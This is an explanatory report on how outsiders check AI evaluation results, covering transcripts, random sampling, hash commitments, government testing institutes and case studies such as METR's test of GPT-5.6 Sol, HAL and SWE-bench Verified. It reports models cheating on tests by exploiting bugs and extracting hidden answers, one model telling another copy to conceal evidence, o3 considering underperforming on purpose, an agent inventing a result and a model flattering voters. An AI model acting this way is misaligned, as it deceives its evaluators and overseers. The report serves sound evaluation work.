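# Outside Review of AI Evaluation Results: Independent Evaluators, Government Institutes and Requests for Individual Samples

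## What it takes for an outsider to check an evaluation result

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do by giving it a set of tasks under fixed conditions and scoring its performance. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in what they usually call a system card. The results inform decisions about release and safeguards. The card normally includes a score, a short account of the method and perhaps an excerpt or two. The company keeps the record of what the model did on each task, so an outsider who wants to check the score has to ask for it.

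A few organisations do this kind of checking or work on how to do it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who build and use them. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds software for reading evaluation records. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes independent auditing of AI companies and studies how it should work. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), tests advanced models for the British government. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models and tries to improve measurement methods. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the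 EU's AI Act and is the only one of the seven with regulatory powers.

### How 200 samples become one score

Suppose a developer reports a score of 60% on 200 programming tasks, and the model attempted each task once. Each attempt is a sample, which consists of the input, everything the model did and the score it received. The full record of a sample is its transcript, which contains the messages, the tool calls (commands the model ran, files it edited), whatever the tools returned and, where the company gives access to it, the model's written reasoning. A grader, usually a program and sometimes another AI model, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Here, 120 attempts passed and 80 failed, which gives the score of 60%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" instead of "sample".

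Now suppose that a reviewer obtains every transcript and reads it. The counts below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| What the reviewer finds | Number | Score after correcting this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks, on which a correct answer could not pass | 16 fails | 120 of 184 (65.2%) |
| Cheating, such as finding the answer online | 10 passes | 110 of 200 (55.0%) |
| Refusals to attempt the task | 12 fails | 120 of 188 (63.8%) |
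| Scoring errors, where the grader rejected a correct answer | 4 fails | 124 of 200 (62.0%) |
| Crashed runs on 20 further tasks, which the developer discarded | 20 missing | 120 of 220 (54.5%) |

If the reviewer removes the broken tasks, fails the cheating attempts and repairs the scoring errors, the result is 114 of 184, or 62%. This is close to the published 60% only because errors in opposite directions cancel. The refusals and crashes are harder to handle because the right treatment depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate what the model could do for a user who gets around its refusals, the reviewer should leave the refusals out, which gives 66%. A reviewer measuring how the whole system performs might keep the refusals as failures and add the crashed runs as failures too, which gives 56%. Both figures are defensible, but a reader who has only the published 60% cannot calculate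 either.

Evaluators have run into every one of these problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the records of 13 models on the airline part of τ-Bench, a test in which the model plays a customer service agent. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average estimated chance that a model would solve a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the team searched for errors partly by looking at tasks that almost every model failed, but it also checked each flagged task by hand. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken.

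Refusals can distort a result just as badly. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking exercises. One model never engaged with the exercise in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly used the tool for submitting answers to repeat an apology tens of thousands of times. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried. Among scoring errors, Kirgis and colleagues list a bug in METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI searched its own old logs for cheating and found agents that had looked up solutions or satisfied the grader without doing the task. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, and failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

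An evaluation result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

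Even if the tasks have no faults, a percentage is ambiguous until the developer states how many attempts the model had. In an example from Anthropic, a model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

### Four questions about the record

Modern evaluation software already keeps the detail that a reviewer needs. In Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that UK AISI created, the log described in UK AISI's *Eval Logs* holds a list of samples, each with its input, output, target and score, in a separate field from the aggregate results. So a developer can usually produce individual samples without much technical trouble. The reviewer who receives them then has four things to establish:

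1. Is the record genuine, or has someone invented or edited it?
2. Did someone choose the samples fairly?
3. Is the population complete? (The population is all the samples from which the selection comes.)
4. Did the developer test the model that it describes?

A transcript is a text file, so anyone who holds it can change a "fail" to a "pass" or delete an embarrassing command. Forgery may be unlikely at a large company, where many employees would have to keep quiet about it. The more common worry is that the developer will choose which transcripts to share. The developer in the example could send 20 authentic transcripts of honest passes, and the reviewer would not know that ten others involved cheating.

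Completeness is harder to establish, because a reviewer cannot see what is missing from a list that someone else drew up. The 20 crashed runs do not appear among the 200 samples. Their removal may be innocent. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other bodies, treats removing incomplete runs as a normal part of preparing data. But a developer could also run the whole evaluation three times and report the best result. To rule that out, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the list, such as the number of runs the developer started or the bills for computing time.

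An outsider needs to know which model was tested because companies produce many versions of a model before they release one, and the versions differ in ability and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which METR quotes, says that the outside testers had no access to the version OpenAI eventually deployed, which had improvements relevant to the tests, including a longer context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Testers can also fail to notice that a setting hasn't had the intended effect. UK AISI set the reasoning of its test models to "high" and discovered afterwards that two of them had hardly used it. One technical solution is to run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and have the chip sign a statement of which software ran there.

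### Hashes, commitments and openings

Cryptography can be used to show that nobody has altered a record since a given date. The method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a changed file gives a different one. Under SHA-256, a common standard, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing files and trying them.

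A reader could work out the contents of a short or predictable file from its hash. If a file contained only the words "Task 137: fail", for example, the reader could hash both possible results and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by mixing the hash with a salt, a long random string that the developer keeps secret.

In the example, the developer might draw a fresh salt for each of the 200 transcripts on 1 March, compute the 200 salted hashes, and publish them in a signed, numbered list. This list is a commitment, which fixes the records without revealing them. On 8 March a reviewer asks for transcript 137. The developer hands it over with its salt, and the reviewer computes the salted hash and compares it with line 137. If they match, the developer had fixed exactly this transcript by 1 March, because changing even one character after that would have produced a different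 hash. Handing over a committed sample with the data that proves the match is called an opening, and it reveals nothing about the other 199 transcripts.

The method depends on the order of events. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) point out that a data holder who knows what an auditor will inspect can alter or fabricate it, so the holder has to commit to the data before anyone knows the selection. A developer could still invent a transcript in February and commit to it in March, and the transcript would pass the check when opened. But the developer wouldn't know which lines the reviewer would pick, so it would have to invent a great many to deceive reliably. A commitment also doesn't prevent omissions. Karamuk and colleagues say of their own method that a sample of the committed items shows their quality but can't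 show that the list is complete. If the developer leaves the crashed runs off the list on 1 March, every later opening will still succeed and the reviewer won't know that runs are missing.

Without a commitment, a reviewer has to take what the developer hands over on trust. A disclosed transcript that reveals a broken task is still good evidence that the task is broken, since a developer has little reason to forge evidence against its own test. But a reviewer who finds no cheating in 20 disclosed transcripts cannot conclude that cheating was rare.

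To reach that conclusion, the reviewer needs to make a random request, meaning one for samples chosen by chance. The developer must also have no control over the draw, which a protocol can ensure by, for instance, taking its random numbers from a public source. If ten of the 200 samples involve cheating and the reviewer draws 20 at random, the chance of missing all ten is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181, or about 34%, so the reviewer has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one. If only one of the 200 involves cheating, the chance of seeing it is 10%. Random requests are therefore better suited to finding widespread problems than rare ones, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

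In a targeted request, a reviewer asks for particular samples because something about them raises a question. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for signs such as successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that ended in tool errors, and models that solve hard tasks while failing easy ones. In UK AISI's study, the length of the transcripts revealed the extent of the refusals, because about 30% of one model's attempts ran to roughly 800 messages. A reviewer can spot an oddity like that from a table of lengths and scores before reading any transcript, so it makes sense to ask for such a table first. However, samples picked for being odd provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs in the rest.

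### Four kinds of outside work

People use terms like "audit" and "third-party assessment" for different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, which covers at most two of those jobs.

An outside evaluator that runs its own tests knows its samples are genuine and complete, though it still depends on the developer to supply the right model. Its readers may not be able to check the samples themselves. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before an evaluator publishes, so an evaluator may have every transcript but be unable to show any of them to anyone else. These terms are hard to reconcile with the advice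 in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is to maximise transparency by default and enable other evaluators to replicate the work where feasible.

An outsider can instead review the developer's evidence. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, OpenAI trained it further for dangerous abilities. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could repeat that experiment. OpenAI shared samples and details of the method with outside assessors over several weeks, and changed the procedure after their comments. All four questions about the record apply fully to this kind of review, because everything the assessor sees comes from the company under review.

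A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with a law or with the company's own written policy. Samples can help prove that the company ran the evaluations it promised, but the auditor also needs dates, approvals and internal procedures. A company may pass such an audit even if its policy is weak. A good test result doesn't certify that a system is safe either. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI judged the science too young for independent evaluations to provide that certification.

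Someone investigating an incident wants every record from the period when it happened. A random sample is of little use, because the decisive events may appear in only a few transcripts. Missing logs do the most damage in this kind of review.

The first outside reviews of frontier models fell far short of these requirements. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It later described the projects as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations, correcting observers who had taken them for audits. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release decision, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

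By June 2026, access was much better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. The legal position had changed less. METR noted that OpenAI had to approve its post and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the approval concerned only confidentiality, and METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

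## What outsiders found when they read individual samples

METR needed a record of what GPT-5.6 Sol did, not just a list of passes and fails, to produce its three estimates for the model, because it first had to find out which passes came from cheating. In three other cases from 2025 and 2026, people also reached a different view of a score after reading individual samples. These cases can't show how often a close reading would change the view of a score, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have little to publish.

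### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's test as a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results, on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can run.

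The formula helps explain why the treatment of cheating mattered so much. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours has a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours has a chance of over 99%. On a 24-hour task, the chances are 32% and 92%. The two estimates therefore lead to different predictions mostly for the longest tasks. If a few results on those tasks change from fail to pass, the curve may not fall to 50% within the range of task lengths tested, and the horizon then has to be extrapolated.

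METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, though METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate.

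Each of the three ways of counting these attempts can bias the estimate. METR's standard rule is to count them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 40 hours. This may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them avoids bias only if the model cheated equally often on all kinds of task. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts left gaps in the results for long tasks, which is why the 71-hour estimate is so uncertain.

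The choice of rule determines how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR based its assessment of risk on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three numbers. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research.

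The raw reasoning that OpenAI shared with METR can contain evidence that the score doesn't reflect. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, considered underperforming on a test and then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it. METR saw a good deal of reasoning about the evaluation environment from GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to hide it. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Such concealment limits what anyone can learn from a clean set of transcripts.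 METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle the matter, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Readers of METR's post can choose between the three counting rules. But the post describes only two of the cheating attempts, so they can't use it to check how METR distinguished cheating from ingenuity.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A group at Princeton University published all of its transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a public ranking of AI agents. For the ranking, the group ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, and their model calls came to 2.5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than a research team could read.

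The team therefore had GPT-5 do most of the reading. They used it with Docent, Transluce's software for searching transcripts, on 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. The researchers started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had broken an instruction or gamed the test, and refined each one until GPT-5 had precise criteria to apply. On one benchmark of web tasks, for example, they defined "tool use failure" as at least two consecutive failed attempts at the same action without changing approach.

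People then checked some of the transcripts that GPT-5 had flagged. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. They did not measure how many problems GPT-5 had missed, because confirming that a long transcript contains no problem is much harder than confirming a flagged problem. The method is therefore good at finding examples, but its counts may be too low.

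Some of the faults were in how the agents behaved. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks, an agent found the answers online instead of working them out. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes one case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across the benchmark's dataset in a web search, opened the page and found the answer. DeepSeek V3 could not open a file it needed to reproduce a paper's results, so it submitted a made-up fixed value. Agents also booked flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmark scores did not reflect how serious such an error was, since an agent that leaks a user's card details gets the same zero as one that declines to answer.

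Other faults were in the tests. On three benchmarks, GPT-5 flagged an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, in 40% to 56% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the obstacle or failed later anyway. To find out, they would have had to fix the problem and restart each run from the point of failure, which would have taken too much computing time.

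The most damaging discovery concerned τ-Bench, the customer service test. The team had used an agent from the benchmark's official code repository, and the file of worked examples that came with it contained actual questions from the test. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on these runs when the Docent analysis exposed the leak, and they threw out every result from that agent. They believe they might otherwise have published inflated scores. They could not have detected the leak from the scores alone, because a model that has seen some of the answers can score as well as a more capable one.

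Reading samples can also lead to a higher score. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research papers. On its hard version, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grading by hand, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the underestimate to overly strict limits on which numerical answers the grader would accept. The team declared the benchmark solved after the correction, whereas the first score suggests that a fifth of the tasks are still too hard for the model.

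Princeton encrypts the transcripts it publishes to keep programs that collect web pages for AI training from picking up the test questions and answers. Anyone can still read the transcripts by using the decryption script on the same website.

Even with a full set of logs, a reader may not be sure which model produced them. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that runs other developers' models for its customers, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day it was released but kept the old name. Results from before and after the switch appear to describe the same model, but they come from different versions and cannot be compared.

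### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The identity of the model was also disputed in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. On LMArena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Meta's launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison copied to his blog, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the official version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on LMArena.

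The dispute over Llama 4's LMArena rating was about whether it described the model Meta had released, so people could object to the rating without doubting the votes. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, in Meta's defence, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied.

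LMArena responded by publishing over 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with the users' prompts and votes and the models' answers. The Decoder (2025) concluded from them that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. A commenter on the blog thezvi complained that it was hard to find a Maverick answer that didn't open by praising the user's question. Readers could judge whether the winning answers were better or only more flattering, but they had to trust LMArena that the published comparisons were typical. The comparisons had no bearing on the accusation about training data.

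LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which gave a better idea of how much the customisation had mattered. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked around 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The published samples suggested a reason for the gap, but nobody could have estimated its size by reading them.

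In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena promised to update its leaderboard policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations" and decided to score only the unmodified version of Maverick from then on. Requiring developers to disclose which version they had entered would have prevented most of the confusion, with much less effort than a public review of 2,000 conversations.

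### The broken tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create the coding test SWE-bench Verified and reported its own models' scores on it, so it was not really an outsider when it audited the test. However, the problems and tests are public, so anyone can look up the faults OpenAI described.

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some tests check that the fix works, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. The original 2023 SWE-bench had many unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that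 the company wanted to know whether the models or the test was limiting progress.

OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, the tests for one problem from the pylint project import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests check for something that isn't in the description. For example, the description of one problem from the mathematics library sympy covers one bug, but the tests cover three. The other seven have miscellaneous faults.

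The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, which o3 often failed. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to pass, so problems that a model often fails will include an unusually large share of such tests. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and this is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Those probably contain few tests that are too strict, since o3 passed them consistently, but they may contain tests that are too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software projects' maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

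A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The model with the best score, 80.9%, might therefore have had almost nothing left to solve, or it might have passed some of the faulty problems by remembering the answers. OpenAI found evidence of remembered answers in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the Django software, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". A reviewer who saw only that the model had passed could not have known that it was drawing on its memory of later versions.

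To see how far this went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of one problem and its official solution from only the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced parts of solutions. This proves that each model had seen some of the material in training, but it doesn't show how much that helped them. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, although that test also has many broken tasks.

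### Should developers publish transcripts to everyone?

The best argument for publishing records is that other people find uses for them that the publisher did not plan. Kirgis and colleagues built their catalogue of evaluation faults partly by reading hundreds of transcripts from public leaderboards, including HAL. Outsiders can also improve a result when they have the test itself. The rescoring of CORE-Bench came in the same week that the researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted the Princeton team about better agent software for Claude Opus 4.5, according to a December 2025 post on the project's *Insights* page. SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have also begun releasing transcripts.

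Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't rely on better tests alone, because no designer can foresee every exploit and analysing existing transcripts costs far less than running more evaluations. The first point is convincing given the history of SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers had approved every problem. Both points are reasons for somebody to read the transcripts, but they don't show that everybody should be able to, and open publication has several drawbacks.

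Publishing transcripts can spoil a test. A transcript usually contains the question and often the answer, so a future model may learn both in training, or an agent may find them during a web search, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers placed in a file so that developers can filter it out of their training data. HAL's encryption serves a similar purpose. These measures work well against accidental exposure, but they won't stop a developer who wants to train on the test, and an agent that can browse the web and run commands could download the decryption script. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing transcripts only after it has retired the test, but they may then come too late to affect the decision that the score informed.

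Some transcripts are dangerous to publish. A successful attempt at a hacking exercise may amount to working instructions for an attack, and HAL's encryption method would not stop someone who wanted to read it. An earlier archive from the same project, agent-evals' *results*, includes encrypted runs of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. The developer could remove the dangerous passages, but reviewers often need them to judge whether the model succeeded. For tests like these, it makes more sense to show complete transcripts to a few vetted readers, as UK AISI and CAISI do when they review their own hacking tests, and to publish only a table of results. Conversations with real users need similar care because people put private information into their prompts.

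Developers also worry that competitors will copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the result. The objection is much stronger for a release on the scale of HAL's that includes raw reasoning than for a small sample. A rival would learn little from 20 transcripts, and it can already buy any number of ordinary answers from a model on public sale.

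The developer could publish the messages and tool calls and leave out the reasoning. Readers would still see an agent look up an answer or charge the wrong card, but they would lose the kind of evidence that revealed GPT-5.2's memory of Django. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to read the reasoning in confidence, as METR did. There may also be a safety reason not to publish the reasoning. METR credits OpenAI for not training its models on how their reasoning looks, because such training would pressure them to conceal their intentions. A company that expected journalists to quote every embarrassing line might find it harder to keep to that policy.

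## Government testing institutes that depend on voluntary access

A government institute can avoid most doubts about a developer's records by running the test itself. UK AISI and CAISI test models before release, often in versions without the usual safeguards, and have the full transcripts of their own tests. But unlike the EU AI Office, neither can require a developer to hand over a model, and neither has an automatic right to the transcripts of the developer's tests.

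### What the two institutes do

UK AISI says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are. It tests for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, and studies effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concentrates on national security. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, has made it the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

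CAISI has agreements with five developers. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. UK AISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

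Both institutes test models before and after release. In its early pilots, UK AISI started with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including checks and reporting. It moved on to slower work only if the first results were concerning or surprising, and staff might not look closely at particular successes and failures until then. This saved time, but a fault that lowers a score can make a model look reassuringly weak, so nobody looks further. UK AISI's later study of 6,390 transcripts found several such faults besides the refusals. For example, the models were instructed to call a tool on every turn, but two agents did so less than half the time.

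### Access in late 2026

Voluntary access can disappear at short notice. In September 2026 Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this block as fact. A Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, was more careful, noting that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. But UK AISI did acknowledge, in a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the model came out.

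On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He has said that Britain might legislate if voluntary arrangements stop protecting the public. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

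American testing is voluntary too. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

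CAISI was in a weak position by then. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It had lost two directors since April and had no permanent head. Its new name, CAISSI, includes the word "superintelligence". Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

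### What the agreements disclose

An institute may be unable to explain a developer's published score from the transcripts of its own tests. Suppose a developer reports 60% on a hacking test and an institute gets 45% on the same tasks. The developer may have given the model different instructions, more attempts per task or internet access. To find out, the institute needs the developer's transcripts, or at least its test settings.

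According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, and CAISI learned of the difference only because the other evaluators had posted their transcripts.

There is little public information about whether an institute can ask a developer for such records. NIST announced the May agreements without publishing their text. It mentioned information-sharing, testing in classified settings and the participation of evaluators from across government, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. So officials outside CAISI can see results that the public can't. NIST did not disclose whether CAISI may read the transcripts behind a developer's own scores, or whether the developer can veto what CAISI publishes.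 In Britain, Narayan has described the voluntary agreements in terms of access to models, which differs from access to test records.

A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would go further. It would require developers of certain powerful models to give the National Security Agency the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release it if the government missed the deadline. "Information about safety tests" could mean anything from a summary to every transcript, so such a duty would be much more useful to a reviewer if the regulations mentioned individual samples.

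### Inspect as a record-keeping system

If a developer did agree to share samples, UK AISI's Inspect software would make this easy. Inspect, which CAISI also uses, writes a log file for each evaluation run. According to UK AISI's *Eval Logs* documentation, the log records the samples, the overall results, the task, the model's name, the settings and whether the run finished or stopped with an error. Each sample has an ID and an "epoch" number, which distinguishes repeated attempts at the same task.

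A user can retrieve one sample by giving Inspect the name of the log file, the sample's ID and its epoch. If the log is in the standard compressed format, Inspect can read that sample without loading the rest of the file, which is very useful when transcripts are long. Inspect can also produce a short summary of every sample, which a reviewer could read before requesting specific samples.

Even a detailed log has limits as evidence, because a developer can edit it, or delete it to hide a run. The person or service running the test supplies the model name in the log, so that name would not have shown Together AI's unannounced switch to a newer version of DeepSeek R1.

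CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* also describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching transcripts that UK AISI worked with Meridian Labs to build. The user designs a "scanner" to look for a particular behaviour across a set of transcripts, then checks its results and refines it. CAISI helped shape the tool's features, drawing on its experience of looking for cheating.

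### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI had too many old transcripts for people to read, so it built a review system on top of Inspect. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes it. Three AI models each received a transcript, its original score and information about the intended solution. They also received a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model gave any suspected cheating a confidence score from 1 to 10, justified it and cited the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case as detected if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

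Without the intended solutions, the reviewers often mistook a legitimate solution for a trick, particularly in hacking exercises, where the designers hide the answer in many different ways. An outsider who requests samples should therefore also ask for the intended solutions, because the transcripts may be hard to judge without them.

CAISI reported these rates of successful cheating, all of which are minimum figures because the reviewers may have missed some cases:

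| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking tasks) | Found answers online | 0.3% |
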